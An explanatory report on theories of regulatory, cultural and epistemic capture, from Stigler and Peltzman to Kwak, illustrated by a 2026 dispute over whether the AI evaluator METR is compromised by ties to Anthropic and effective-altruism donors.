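# Regulatory, cultural and epistemic capture as charges against expert communities

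## What a charge of capture says, and what expert communities are

In the study of government, a public body is captured when it has come to serve somebody other than the public. Economists and political scientists developed the idea to explain why regulators sometimes favour the industries they oversee. Critics now bring the same charge against scientists, analysts and evaluators who advise governments but do not regulate anything.

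The word "capture" covers three accusations. In *regulatory capture*, an industry repeatedly steers its regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's interests. In *cultural capture*, regulators or experts come to share the beliefs of the people they oversee, through group identity, status and personal networks rather than payment. In *epistemic capture*, as the term is used here, funders or a movement committed to a conclusion shape what an expert community asks, believes and hires for.

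### One accusation, three readings

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. He named as an example METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies what advanced AI systems can do and whether their developers might lose control of them.

Within days Bass (2026), a Substack writer, published a long post on X calling for a congressional investigation. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had put Anthropic shares into his foundation, Good Ventures. Bass valued the shares at more than $7.7 billion and argued that METR depends on that money and so needs Anthropic not to fail. He added that the same fortune funds journalism about AI "doom", that the people involved "just shuffle between organizations", and that they form an "ideological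 monoculture".

The post drew nearly 5 million views, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which did not check its claims. Some are doubtful. The $7.7 billion matches 0.8% of Anthropic at its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, but Protos cites Forbes for 0.8% as an upper bound on the holding. Moskovitz replied that the shares sit entirely in the foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Bass also wrote that the evaluator is "on Anthropic's payroll", but METR says it has taken no funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models. Neither Good Ventures nor its sister organisation Coefficient Giving appears among the donors METR names, but that list is incomplete. The remaining argument is that METR depends on Anthropic indirectly, through donors whose wealth rises with Anthropic's.

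Townhall's *Dario Amodei Wants His Woke Globalist Friends to Police AI* (2026), a partisan article, reports that critics object to "shared personnel, investors, and assumptions about AI risk", and that METR denies the characterisation. It is unclear what kind of capture this would be. Shared investors suggest that a company is buying leniency, shared personnel suggest a social circle whose members go easy on one another, and shared assumptions suggest a movement that decided the answer in advance.

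David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, has made more than one of these accusations, one against a company and another against a movement. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that in October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that he has also attacked a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations tied to the effective altruism movement.

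### The five parts of a capture charge

A critic who alleges capture owes an answer on five points. The *captor* is the party that did the capturing, and the *captive* is the body or community that gave way. The *channel* is the route by which the influence travelled, such as jobs, money, friendship, information or selection. Then there is the *shift*, the change in policy or belief that the influence produced. The *public-interest baseline* is the policy or belief that would have prevailed without it. The accusation against METR comes out differently under each reading:

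| | Regulatory capture | Cultural capture | Epistemic capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captor | Anthropic | The social circle that METR's staff share with AI company staff | Donors and the effective altruism movement |
| Captive | METR, and lawmakers who rely on it | METR's evaluators | AI safety experts in general, perhaps including Anthropic's own |
| Channel | Money that grows with Anthropic's value | Friendship, past jobs, shared offices | Grants, training and hiring |
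| Shift | Lenient reviews, or rules that burden smaller rivals | Benefit of the doubt for familiar people | More belief in AI catastrophe than the evidence supports |
| Baseline | The findings of an evaluator with no stake in Anthropic | The findings of evaluators who knew nobody there | What the field would study and believe with other backers |

Bass gives names and sums for the captor, the captive and the channel, but is vaguer about the shift and describes it in two opposite ways. If METR protects Anthropic, its reports should understate the danger of Anthropic's models. If the network sells fear, its output should overstate the danger of AI. Both could be true, since a field might exaggerate the general threat and still judge one company leniently, but they need different evidence. A critic who treats alarming and reassuring reports as equally good evidence of capture has made a claim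 that no report could count against.

People can dispute the baseline even when the facts are old and public. In the 1990s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate tobacco under an existing law on food, drugs and cosmetics. The legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar treated the attempt as plainly right and attributed the opposition to capture by the tobacco industry. Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, objects that the law would seemingly have forced tobacco off the legal market, so someone with no sympathy for cigarette makers could still have opposed the move. Every former chief counsel of the FDA opposed it. Whether those lawyers seem captured or merely cautious depends on one's view of what the public interest required.

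### What Carpenter and Moss ask for

This report uses the definition of regulatory capture from Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Capture is a result or process in which regulation, as legislators write it or as officials apply it, moves "consistently or repeatedly" from the public interest toward the regulated industry's interests "by the intent and action of the industry itself." Under this definition, a single decision that pleases a company is not capture, and neither is a rule from which the company happens to profit.

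Carpenter and Moss derive three standards of proof from the definition. The accuser should (1) offer a model of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn, (2) show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and (3) show that the industry acted intentionally and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. "Industry" is partly shorthand, since Carpenter and Moss allow that unions or activists can also capture a regulation. A donor or a movement could therefore be the captor too.

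The two editors complain, in Wallach's paraphrase, that most people who allege capture make no effort to establish a well-specified causal claim. Accusers can usually point only to a motive or a beneficiary.

In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads. Olney wrote that the older the commission got, the more it would take the railroads' view of things. The letter shows only that one observer with a stake in the matter predicted capture, though scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence of capture.

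Showing that someone benefits proves just as little. George Stigler, whose economic theory of regulation shaped the field, inferred a law's purpose from who gained by it. The economist Roger Noll answered that any regulation redistributes income, so anyone looking for winners is almost certain to find some. The same applies to expert advice, since nearly any recommendation will benefit somebody.

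Bass argues that nobody can trust the assessments of the organisations around METR because those organisations need Anthropic to prosper. By Carpenter and Moss's standards, such a motive is a reason to investigate but falls far short of establishing capture. They concede that such a strict standard may cause observers to miss some real capture, but they think false diagnoses are currently far more common. Even in the case they rank closest to full proof, airline regulation by the now abolished Civil Aeronautics Board, the industry's causal role remains in doubt.

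### What an expert community is

Political scientists call a network of policy experts an *epistemic community*, from the Greek word for knowledge. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers can use. Its members have four things in common. The scientists who worked to protect the ozone layer, one of the cases in the issue, can illustrate them:

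- shared values that give them a reason to act (the atmosphere is worth protecting);
- shared beliefs about cause and effect (certain industrial chemicals destroy ozone);
- shared standards for judging what counts as knowledge (which measurements and models to trust);
- a common policy enterprise (getting governments to restrict the chemicals).

Members of an epistemic community need not be natural scientists or come from one discipline, but *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that most later research had looked only at groups of scientists.

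Such communities gain influence when officials are uncertain. Officials who face a technical problem often cannot tell what their country's interest is, let alone how to pursue it, so they turn to specialists. The specialists give them an interpretation rather than guesswork or raw data, and Haas says explicitly that a community's broader worldview informs its advice. As its members take up posts in ministries and international secretariats, that worldview can become part of how the institutions work.

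A shared outlook, which hostile critics call "ideological monoculture", is not by itself evidence of capture, because every epistemic community has one to some degree. The critic has to show that a captor put the outlook there, or keeps it in place against the evidence. This is difficult where a movement helped to found the field, since the supposed captor and captive may then be largely the same people.

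### Why an adviser is a different target from an agency

An agency accused of capture has usually made a decision, such as writing a rule, granting a licence or declining to prosecute, and the accuser can argue about what caused it. Experts don't issue rules, so a charge against them has to claim both that someone distorted their advice and that the advice affected policy. Either claim can be false while the other is true. A company may control experts whom no official listens to, and an influential community may have reached its views honestly.

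Haas and his contributors tested whether advice mattered by comparing what policymakers believed and did in one country over time, and by comparing countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not. These comparisons were meant to separate the experts' effect from that of ordinary politics. In one of the studies, on the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War, experts could agree only in areas well away from political conflict. Officials may also choose advisers who already agree with them, in which case advice and policy will match even though the advice had no effect.

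Showing that somebody distorted the advice is even harder. The economist Luigi Zingales has argued that business interests have captured academic economists, who hope for seats on corporate boards and need data that only companies hold. He alleges "subtle biases" across many publications, so there is no single decision to examine, as there would be with an agency. Wallach calls the charge a rather unspecific anxiety and doubts that it fits the definition of capture at the front of the same book.

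Embedded evaluators would stand somewhere between the two. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that bank regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it. If that is right, METR would have the power of an adviser, which depends on what it reports and who acts on the reports.

### Three communities

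**AI safety experts** are researchers, evaluators and policy specialists who work on severe risks from advanced AI, in companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes. AI companies pay the experts on their own staffs, and private donors support much of the nonprofit work. Governments provide some money too. METR lists the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute as a partner and funder, and earns a small part of its income from technical assistance to the European AI Office. METR has also run risk assessments with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. So the experts advise both governments and the companies that governments might regulate.

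Much of the early money and many of the early people came from *effective altruism*, a philanthropic and intellectual movement that tries to do the most good with the resources it has. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* traces the movement to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that distance does not weaken the duty to save a life. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell to measure how much good charities do. Two years later the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord started a group whose members pledge a tenth of their income. The movement's main causes today are global poverty, farmed animals and global catastrophic risk. AI falls under the last of these, partly through the influence of the neighbouring rationalist community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

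Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of its money. Karnofsky, who co-founded it, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. Dario Amodei says he is not part of the effective altruism movement. The Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) notes that critics call the attack a distraction from growing public concern about AI risk.

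**Arms control experts** study how states can limit weapons, especially nuclear ones, and how each side can check that the other complies. They work in universities, policy institutes, weapons laboratories and ministries. Governments pay many of them, directly or by contract, and private foundations support others. They advise the officials who negotiate treaties and the legislators who vote on them. Treaties bind states, so the government that pays an expert may also be one that the treaty restrains. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits a community of American arms control experts with a key role in spreading the idea of nuclear arms control internationally. He found that the community consisted of several factions with common ground against shared rivals, which suggests that a community can be influential without being uniform.

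**Public health experts** include epidemiologists, physicians, statisticians and the scientific staff of health agencies. Governments employ many of them and fund much of the university research, and foundations and drug companies fund some of the rest. These experts advise health ministries, drug regulators and international bodies such as the World Health Organization. The line between adviser and agency is often unclear, because an agency like the FDA both employs the experts and makes the decisions. Drug companies also help fund the FDA through the fees they pay for reviews. Wallach reports that Carpenter is sympathetic to the view that these fees let the pharmaceutical industry shape debate over drug regulation and led to hurried reviews. Cuéllar, by contrast, describes three cases in which health agencies with a reputation for neutral, science-based competence overcame concerted industry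 opposition.

### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Even if every link in Bass's chain held, from the shares to the foundation to METR's budget, Anthropic's models might still be as dangerous, or as safe, as METR reports. Philosophers call it the *genetic fallacy* to infer that a belief is false from where it came from, though a belief's origin can still affect how much confidence it deserves. To show that METR is wrong about a model, somebody has to test the model or find the error in METR's work.

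Wallach argues that, in practice, an accusation of capture lets the accuser skip showing why a policy is bad, because anyone who defends it can be dismissed as a knowing or unknowing tool of special interests. A belief that spread because of money may be more accurate than the one it replaced. For example, a donor who pays for research on a neglected danger changes what a field studies and believes. If the danger is real, the donor has brought the field closer to the truth.

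## Regulatory capture by the regulated industry

For much of the twentieth century, most economists believed that governments regulated industries to correct market failures such as monopoly and pollution. In *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2021), a collection of anniversary essays, Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues trace the break with this view to a study of electric utilities in which George Stigler and Claire Friedland found no evidence that regulation lowered prices for consumers. Stigler wanted to know why regulation existed and lasted if it failed at its stated purpose. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he answered that, "as a rule", an industry acquires its own regulation, and that the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit.

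### Stigler's argument

The argument starts from a power that the state has and firms lack, which is the power to coerce. The state can take money through taxes, and it can order firms and households to act without their consent. An industry that gets the state to use this power on its behalf can raise its profits. Stigler names four benefits that industries seek:

- a direct subsidy, such as the $1.5 billion in "air mail" payments that US airlines had received by 1968, whether or not they carried mail;
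- control over the entry of new rivals (the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in a single new major airline since 1938);
- control over substitutes and complements, as when butter producers want the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread;
- price-fixing with the force of law, such as the ban on banks paying interest on ordinary current accounts.

Cash subsidies are often less attractive to an industry than they look, because they draw in new firms that want a share. At the time, US quotas on imported oil cost the country at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. Stigler estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have been equally attractive to the industry. But refiners would have had to split the cash with every new refinery, whereas the quotas went to the existing ones. He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry.

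The next premise, which Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson, is that small groups organise more easily than large ones. Suppose, for example, that a rule brings five firms $20 million each and costs 50 million consumers $3 each. The firms gain $100 million and the consumers lose $150 million, so the country is $50 million worse off. If a $10 million lobbying campaign would decide the matter, any one of the firms could pay for all of it and still come out $10 million ahead.

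The consumers could match that campaign for 20 cents each, but someone would have to collect the money from 50 million people, most of whom have never heard of the rule. A consumer who refuses to pay still gets the lower price if the others win. Most people also value an hour of their time at more than $3, so it is rational for them not to spend one reading about the rule.

The third step concerns politicians. Unlike shoppers, who choose products one at a time, voters choose rarely and have to judge everything at once, through a representative. The representative needs votes and money to stay in office. If she refuses favours to ten large industries, all ten will back her opponent, and the consumers she protected won't notice. Stigler argues that nobody can hold a seat on the combined support of everyone who opposes oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary shipyards. In return for favours,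 industries give parties campaign contributions, help with fund-raising and jobs for party workers. He also conjectures that many politicians are lawyers because a company can legally reward a congressman by hiring his law firm, but would have to bribe a congressman who was a physician.

These premises imply that industries will tend to acquire regulation, though not in the form that would bring them the most profit. Small firms have votes too, so they get more than their market share would suggest. The original oil quotas let the smallest refineries import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. Official procedure is slow and expensive. Outsiders also influence the outcome, as when small towns obtain television channels that the broadcasters would rather have placed elsewhere.

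Stigler thought economists who criticised the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring the railroads might as well have criticised a grocery chain for selling groceries. He argued that the commission would change only if its political support changed or if commissioners' rewards no longer depended on serving the carriers. His account assumes that everyone acts from self-interest, an assumption the legal scholar James Kwak has since criticised as too narrow a view of what motivates regulators.

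### Trucks and barbers

Stigler tested the theory on two kinds of state regulation. By the early 1930s every US state limited the weight of trucks, which had begun to take freight from the railroads. The railroads' influence was sometimes obvious. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

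Stigler used regression, a statistical method that estimates how closely each of several factors is associated with an outcome, to study states' truck weight limits across the country in 1932–33. He expected higher limits where farmers owned many trucks, because farmers were politically powerful. He also expected them where the average railroad haul was long, because trucks competed with railroads mainly over short distances, and where a larger share of highways had a high-quality surface, because the public would worry less about damage to good roads.

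| One more unit of | Four-wheel truck limit | Six-wheel truck limit |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks per 1,000 farm workers | +34 lb (t = 3.99) | +44 lb (t = 2.01) |
| Average rail haul, in miles | +29 lb (t = 2.77) | +79 lb (t = 2.97) |
| Percentage of roads with a good surface | +264 lb (t above 3) | +253 lb (t = 1.15) |

The t-value compares an estimate with its margin of uncertainty, and a value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. All six estimates are in the direction Stigler predicted, and five meet that threshold. Together the three factors account for about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

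However, a state with no captured officials could produce the same pattern. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that thinly populated states would have longer rail hauls, because goods have further to travel, and that heavy trucks would endanger fewer people there. Such a state might allow heavier trucks for good reasons unrelated to the railroads' wishes. The effect of road quality also suggests that something besides industry pressure influenced the limits.

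The other test concerned occupational licensing, which bars people without a licence from practising an occupation. For 11 occupations, including barbers, lawyers and embalmers, Stigler looked at the year in which each state first regulated entry. He predicted that states would regulate earlier where the occupation made up a larger part of the workforce, and where more of its members lived in big cities and could organise more easily. Of the 22 resulting estimates, nine were statistically significant by his standard, and all nine had the expected sign. Many of the rest had the wrong sign. When he pooled the occupations, only the share of members living in big cities mattered, not the occupation's share of the workforce.

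Stigler called these results "not robust" and partly blamed crude data. For example, he measured barbers in 1930, although 14 states already licensed them by 1910. A comparison across occupations supported his theory better. Licensed professions had higher average incomes in 1960 ($8,741, against $5,768 for unlicensed ones), though licensing may have caused some of the difference. Their members also worked less often for businesses, which have a reason to resist licensing. Veterinarians, whose customers are mostly livestock farmers, got licences later in states with a lot of livestock, which fits the idea that organised customers can resist licensing.

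Carrigan and Coglianese offer an explanation without capture here too. If licensing protects customers who can't judge quality for themselves, a public-spirited state would introduce it first where many people buy and sell the service. Coglianese, writing in the online magazine ProMarket, adds that Stigler ran only the most basic regressions and did not check whether the results held under other reasonable analytical choices. The truck data fit the theory fairly well and the licensing data weakly, but sensible policy could also have produced both results.

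### Peltzman's regulator

In Stigler's account, the industry outbids consumers. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, formalized this account and gave consumers some weight. In his model, the regulator wants as much political support as possible, and gains it from producers when profits rise but loses it among consumers when prices rise.

Another invented example shows what such a regulator would do. A product costs $10 to make. At a price of *p* dollars, people buy 30 − *p* million units, so the industry's profit in millions of dollars is (*p* − 10)(30 − *p*). Consumers' anger equals the square of the mark-up, (*p* − 10)², because people barely notice the first dollar and resent each further dollar more than the last. Support equals profit minus anger.

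| Price | Industry profit ($ million) | Consumer anger | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $12 | 36 | 4 | 32 |
| $15 | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| $18 | 96 | 64 | 32 |
| $20 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The industry would charge $20 if it could set the price itself. The regulator prefers $15, which gives the firms three-quarters of the maximum profit. Near $20 the profit curve is almost flat, so the regulator can calm consumers considerably by lowering the price, while barely reducing the firms' profit. Near $10, a small increase pleases the firms and hardly anyone else notices.

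If *M* is support and π(*p*) is profit at price *p*, the regulator chooses the price at which M<sub>π</sub> · π′(*p*) = −M<sub>p</sub>. The left side is the support gained from the extra profit of a slightly higher price, and the right side is the support lost to the higher price itself. At the price that maximises profit, the left side is zero, but a higher price would still lose consumers' support. The regulator therefore sets a lower price than the industry wants, so capture is partial.

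The balance between the two sides can also change. If consumers in the example became twice as angry at every price, the regulator's best price would fall to about $13.33 and profit to about $56 million. So a regulator might become less friendly to an industry without becoming more honest. The refinement is more realistic than Stigler's version but harder to refute, because a decision that hurts the industry no longer counts against it. Testing it would require checking whether decisions shift as the strength of the two sides shifts.

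### Barriers, loopholes and the size of the damage

Stigler was thinking of capture that adds rules to keep competitors out. Carpenter, in Lancieri and colleagues' collection, contrasts it with *corrosive capture*, in which an agency under an industry's influence weakens a rule that was meant to serve the public. The evidence for the two is opposite, because a company will defend a regulation it obtained to keep competitors out but will want a rule it has weakened to stay weak. Critics accuse AI companies of both kinds of capture.

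Claims that regulation creates barriers to entry often rest on which firms can best afford to comply. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a US workplace standard on cotton dust once they had met it. He presumed that they now valued the cost of compliance as an obstacle to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the standard could also have lasted because of inertia, the many ways to block change in American politics, or public support.

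Even an honest regulator may favour established firms, because it knows more about them than about newcomers and so has less reason to hesitate over their products. Carpenter modelled such a regulator, and he and his colleagues found that the model fits the FDA's conduct far better than Stigler's theory does.

Corrosive capture is no easier to prove. Before the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010, officials and inspectors who oversaw the oil industry socialised with its managers, and their agency ignored the risk of a catastrophe. Carpenter and Moss call capture plausible here but not proven. An investigator would need to show that inspectors passed rigs they would otherwise have failed.

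Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter call it *strong* when the regulation does the public more harm than good, and *weak* when the regulation still does good on balance but less than it would have done without the undue influence. If lobbying reduces a safety rule's net public benefit from $400 million a year to $300 million, the capture is weak, and repealing the rule would cost the public the remaining $300 million a year. A rule that enriched five firms by $100 million and cost consumers $150 million would be strong capture if it had no other benefits.

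Moss and Carpenter think that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured, and suspect that strong capture is far less common, though they have not counted the cases. If they are right, a critic who shows some undue influence has shown something ordinary. That would not mean the public should do without the regulation, and an article in ProMarket argues that capture alone rarely justifies dismantling a regulatory system.

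### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler said little about people who support regulation because they think it is right. The economist Bruce Yandle met both these supporters and self-interested ones when he joined the US Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He had expected to teach the regulators some economics and save the country a great deal of money. But many of the regulators already knew the economics, and people in the affected industries sometimes feared that he would get rid of costly rules.

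Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, used the example of laws that close bars on Sundays to explain what he had seen. Baptists support these laws because they think selling alcohol on Sundays is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close. Regulators don't mind, since a uniform closing day is easy to enforce. Lee, in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, adds that the bootleggers' financial interest might not have been enough to pass the law without the Baptists' moral case.

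The two groups need not conspire or even meet, and the Baptists are sincere: they would want the same law even if there were no bootleggers. A company and a campaigner wanting the same rule therefore does not prove capture, and the campaigner's sincerity does not rule out that someone is exploiting the campaign. The details of the rule are better evidence, especially where they depart from what the campaigners asked for in a way that suits the company.

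In Lancieri and colleagues' collection, Susan Dudley, a former head of the White House office that reviews regulations, applies the idea to more recent alliances. In 2009 US carmakers endorsed tighter fuel-economy standards, which spared them a patchwork of state rules. Amazon has supported a higher federal minimum wage, which would burden its smaller competitors more. Dudley says only that self-interest "may explain" these positions, and her evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. The carmakers and Amazon could have had other reasons, including their public image.

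Who governs also affects which moral arguments succeed, according to *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), which draws on its author's experience in several administrations. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle described the theory as perhaps novel but crude. The theory doesn't specify how much each group contributed to a law's passage. If the Baptists could have passed the law alone, the bootleggers benefited by luck and there was no capture.

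### "As a rule"

The most criticized phrase in Stigler's article is "as a rule". Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the same White House office as Dudley from 2009 to 2012, calls the claim a "fairy tale". He lists regulations that the industry did not acquire. In 2014, for instance, the US government required rearview cameras in new cars over strenuous opposition from carmakers, at a projected cost of more than $600 million a year. Sunstein says that he and his colleagues issued rules like these because they believed the benefits exceeded the costs. He is describing his own motives, but the industry's opposition is documented.

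Carpenter agrees that the theory doesn't fit many regulations, though he thinks Stigler had in mind whole systems of regulation, such as the restrictions on trucking, rather than single rules. Stigler also wrote in the same article that large industries do not always get what they want. On a generous reading, he was describing a tendency, which is much easier to defend but no longer justifies presuming that a particular regulation is captured.

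Industries also lose to other organised groups. Richard Epstein, a legal scholar otherwise sympathetic to Stigler, cites the labour laws of the 1930s and the civil rights laws of the 1960s as examples. He suggests that popular pressure overwhelms an industry while an issue has the public's attention, and that the industry can weaken the law once the public has moved on. Peltzman similarly writes that industries have often fought new regulation, yet usually play a prominent part in running it afterwards. If so, capture should be easiest to find in how officials apply a law some years after it passes.

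Bad policy can have causes other than capture, such as ideology and ignorance. The economist Andrei Shleifer gives the example of American fire departments. Between 1987 and 2017 the number of fires fell by 43% while the number of firefighters rose by 54%. Many fire crews now race ambulances to medical emergencies, which he thinks saves few lives, if any. He thinks officials adopted the practice because they misunderstood the evidence, and that the firefighters' unions then made it impossible to end. Someone who saw only the unions defending the practice might blame them for its adoption too.

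### The deregulation of the 1970s and 1980s

Within a few years of Stigler's article, the United States began to abolish the regulations he had used as examples. Congress and the agencies opened airlines, trucking, natural gas and telecommunications to competition. Stigler's theory, in which established firms use the state to keep out rivals, had not predicted this. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, had already judged the economists' version of capture the most promising theory available, but found significant weaknesses in its logic and evidence.

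In 1970–71 Peltzman worked for President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers on a plan to deregulate trucks and railroads. The truckers and their union lobbied hard against it, while companies that shipped goods, which stood to gain from lower prices, did little. The Republican leader in the House of Representatives called a meeting and explained that most of the 435 members had truckers and a union branch in their districts. The plan failed, as Stigler would have expected.

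The Republican leader was Gerald Ford. As president a few years later, he told his economic advisers to make transport deregulation their highest priority, and within five years every item on the 1971 plan had become law. Peltzman thinks circumstances had changed, since inflation had made falling prices politically valuable and the government was paying billions of dollars to keep bankrupt railroads running. Yandle adds rising fuel prices and population shifts, which made the old regulated truck routes more costly.

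These explanations are reasonable, and they fit Peltzman's model, in which angrier consumers push the regulator away from the industry. But economists supplied them after the event. Stigler wrote that his theory would be wrong if a group with more to gain and lower costs of organising lost to a group with less to gain and higher costs. Trucking comes close to that case, because the truckers were still profiting from regulation and well organised when they lost. Peltzman concedes that economists still lack a good theory of when regulation begins and ends.

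### Captured compared with what?

Neither of Stigler's tests includes a public-interest baseline. He never worked out what weight limit would have protected the roads at a reasonable cost, so his figures can't show how far any state departed from that limit. A baseline is sometimes available for prices. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares on flights between states but not on flights within a single state, and the regulated flights cost much more per passenger mile. That comparison is one reason the airline case is unusually strong.

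Most regulation offers no such comparison. Carpenter suggests that a broad consensus among economists, as on free trade, or abundant evidence of harm, as with tobacco, could substitute for one. The disability rules that the US Department of Justice issued in 2010 for swimming pools, golf courses and other facilities are harder to judge. Sunstein thinks officials adopted them because they were a good idea. Epstein considers them a victory for well-organised disability groups and doubts that such universal rules are worth their cost in many of the places they cover. Anyone deciding between these views would have to estimate what the rules are worth to disabled people and what they cost the facilities' owners.

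## Cultural capture through shared networks and outlook

In the two decades before the financial crisis of 2007–09, US regulators repeatedly decided in favour of the banks. The Federal Reserve let banks expand into the securities business and declined to enforce consumer protection law against some of their affiliates. All four main banking agencies relaxed the rules on how much capital banks had to hold against complex securities. These policies raised short-term profits and made the financial system more fragile.

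In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) doubts that the deregulation before the crisis clearly meets Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture, although it looks like capture. Officials could plausibly believe that deregulation served the public, because free markets were supposed to put capital to its best use and make credit cheaper. The crash does not prove them wrong, since a policy that is sound on average can still end badly, but Kwak is "highly skeptical" that the crisis was a fluke. According to ProMarket, there was no evidence that regulators knowingly acted against the public interest or that industry groups paid them to do so.

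The Office of Thrift Supervision's conduct is easier to explain. It seems to have courted fee-paying lenders by promising lax regulation, and it let one of them, IndyMac, backdate an injection of capital so that the lender looked healthier. Kwak mainly wants to explain why officials who apparently meant well repeatedly resolved doubtful questions in the banks' favour.

### Smiley v. Citibank

In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a California resident, sued Citibank, claiming that the late fees on her credit card broke California law. Under federal law, the interest a national bank charged had to comply only with the law of the state where its credit card subsidiary was based. Citibank had put its subsidiary in South Dakota, which offered favourable rules. The outcome therefore depended on whether a late fee counted as interest.

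While the case was in the courts, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the main regulator of national banks, proposed a regulation stating that it did. Twenty-five states and several consumer organisations supported Smiley before the Supreme Court. Fifteen states, the American Bankers Association and the OCC supported Citibank. The Court acknowledged that the lawsuit seemed to have prompted the regulation but deferred to the OCC, and Citibank won.

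The case shows that a regulator openly helped a bank it supervised, but not why. Kwak himself offers two innocent explanations. The OCC's lawyers may have thought that "interest" in the statute was correctly read to include late fees. Officials may also have thought that the rule would help most customers, because a bank that can't charge late fees has to recover the cost of late payments by raising interest rates for everyone.

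The OCC heard from opponents of overriding state law. When it proposed two more rules that would do so in 2003, it received over 2,700 letters. Most of the letters that weren't form letters opposed the rules, as did a majority in every category of respondent except one part of the banking industry. The OCC made some changes but kept the override.

### Identity

Kwak argues that industry can influence regulators through unspoken, shared ways of seeing the world. He says regulators are more likely to adopt a position if its advocates seem to belong to their own group, have higher status, or move in the same social circles. A bank's lawyer might meet all three conditions for an official if she went to his law school, earns several times his salary and sends her children to the same school as his.

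The evidence on group identity comes mostly from experiments in which researchers divide people into groups at random or by some trivial attribute. In one that Kwak cites, by the economists Yan Chen and Sherry Xin Li, participants gave more money to members of their own group, and were more likely to reward them and less likely to punish them. In another, trainees in a Swiss military officer programme trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, and were more trustworthy towards them. The military had assigned trainees to platoons at random, so the effect could not come from like-minded people having chosen one another.

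Unlike these participants, a bank supervisor has a legal duty to the public and superiors who can overrule her. She also belongs to several groups at once, and the experiments don't show which one will matter to her at work. Kwak argues that it was likely to be the bankers' group. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists, so the same people often worked for regulators and for the industry at different points in their careers. Before 2010 no federal agency had consumer protection as its main task, so few people became bank regulators in order to protect consumers.

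He also describes a visit to a large financial institution in 2010 by staff setting up the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, and named the bank regulator they worked for. Large banks typically have a team of supervisors working on site.

Studies of supervisors provide better evidence. In *I just cannot get you out of my head*, Veltrop and de Haan (2014) surveyed supervisors at two Dutch financial agencies. Those who had worked in the financial sector were more likely to identify with it, and those who identified with it tended to perform worse at supervisory tasks. A strong professional identity as a supervisor reduced the harm. Veltrop and colleagues also combined an experiment with a survey at two Dutch agencies and found that supervisors who identified with the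 sector were more lenient.

These results support the identity mechanism more directly than the platoon evidence does, because the participants were real regulators. However, leniency is a fault only if the supervisor should have been stricter. The finding about professional identity suggests that a former banker need not become a captured supervisor.

### Status

Sheryl Ball and Catherine Eckel gave participants a trivia quiz and then named some of them "stars". The participants believed the award depended on their answers, but it was effectively random. The participants then played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Proposers offered more money to the stars.

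Experiments on imitation are more relevant to Kwak's argument. Cagri Kumru and Lise Vesterlund found that low-status participants tended to copy a high-status participant who donated to charity first, while high-status participants were less likely to copy a low-status one.

Neither experiment involved a technical question on which one answer was better than another. Copying a donation is also a much smaller step than adopting a theory of financial markets. And in real life status often reflects knowledge, so a regulator who defers to a famous economist may be sensibly judging who is likely to be right, whereas the trivia stars had done nothing to deserve their bonus.

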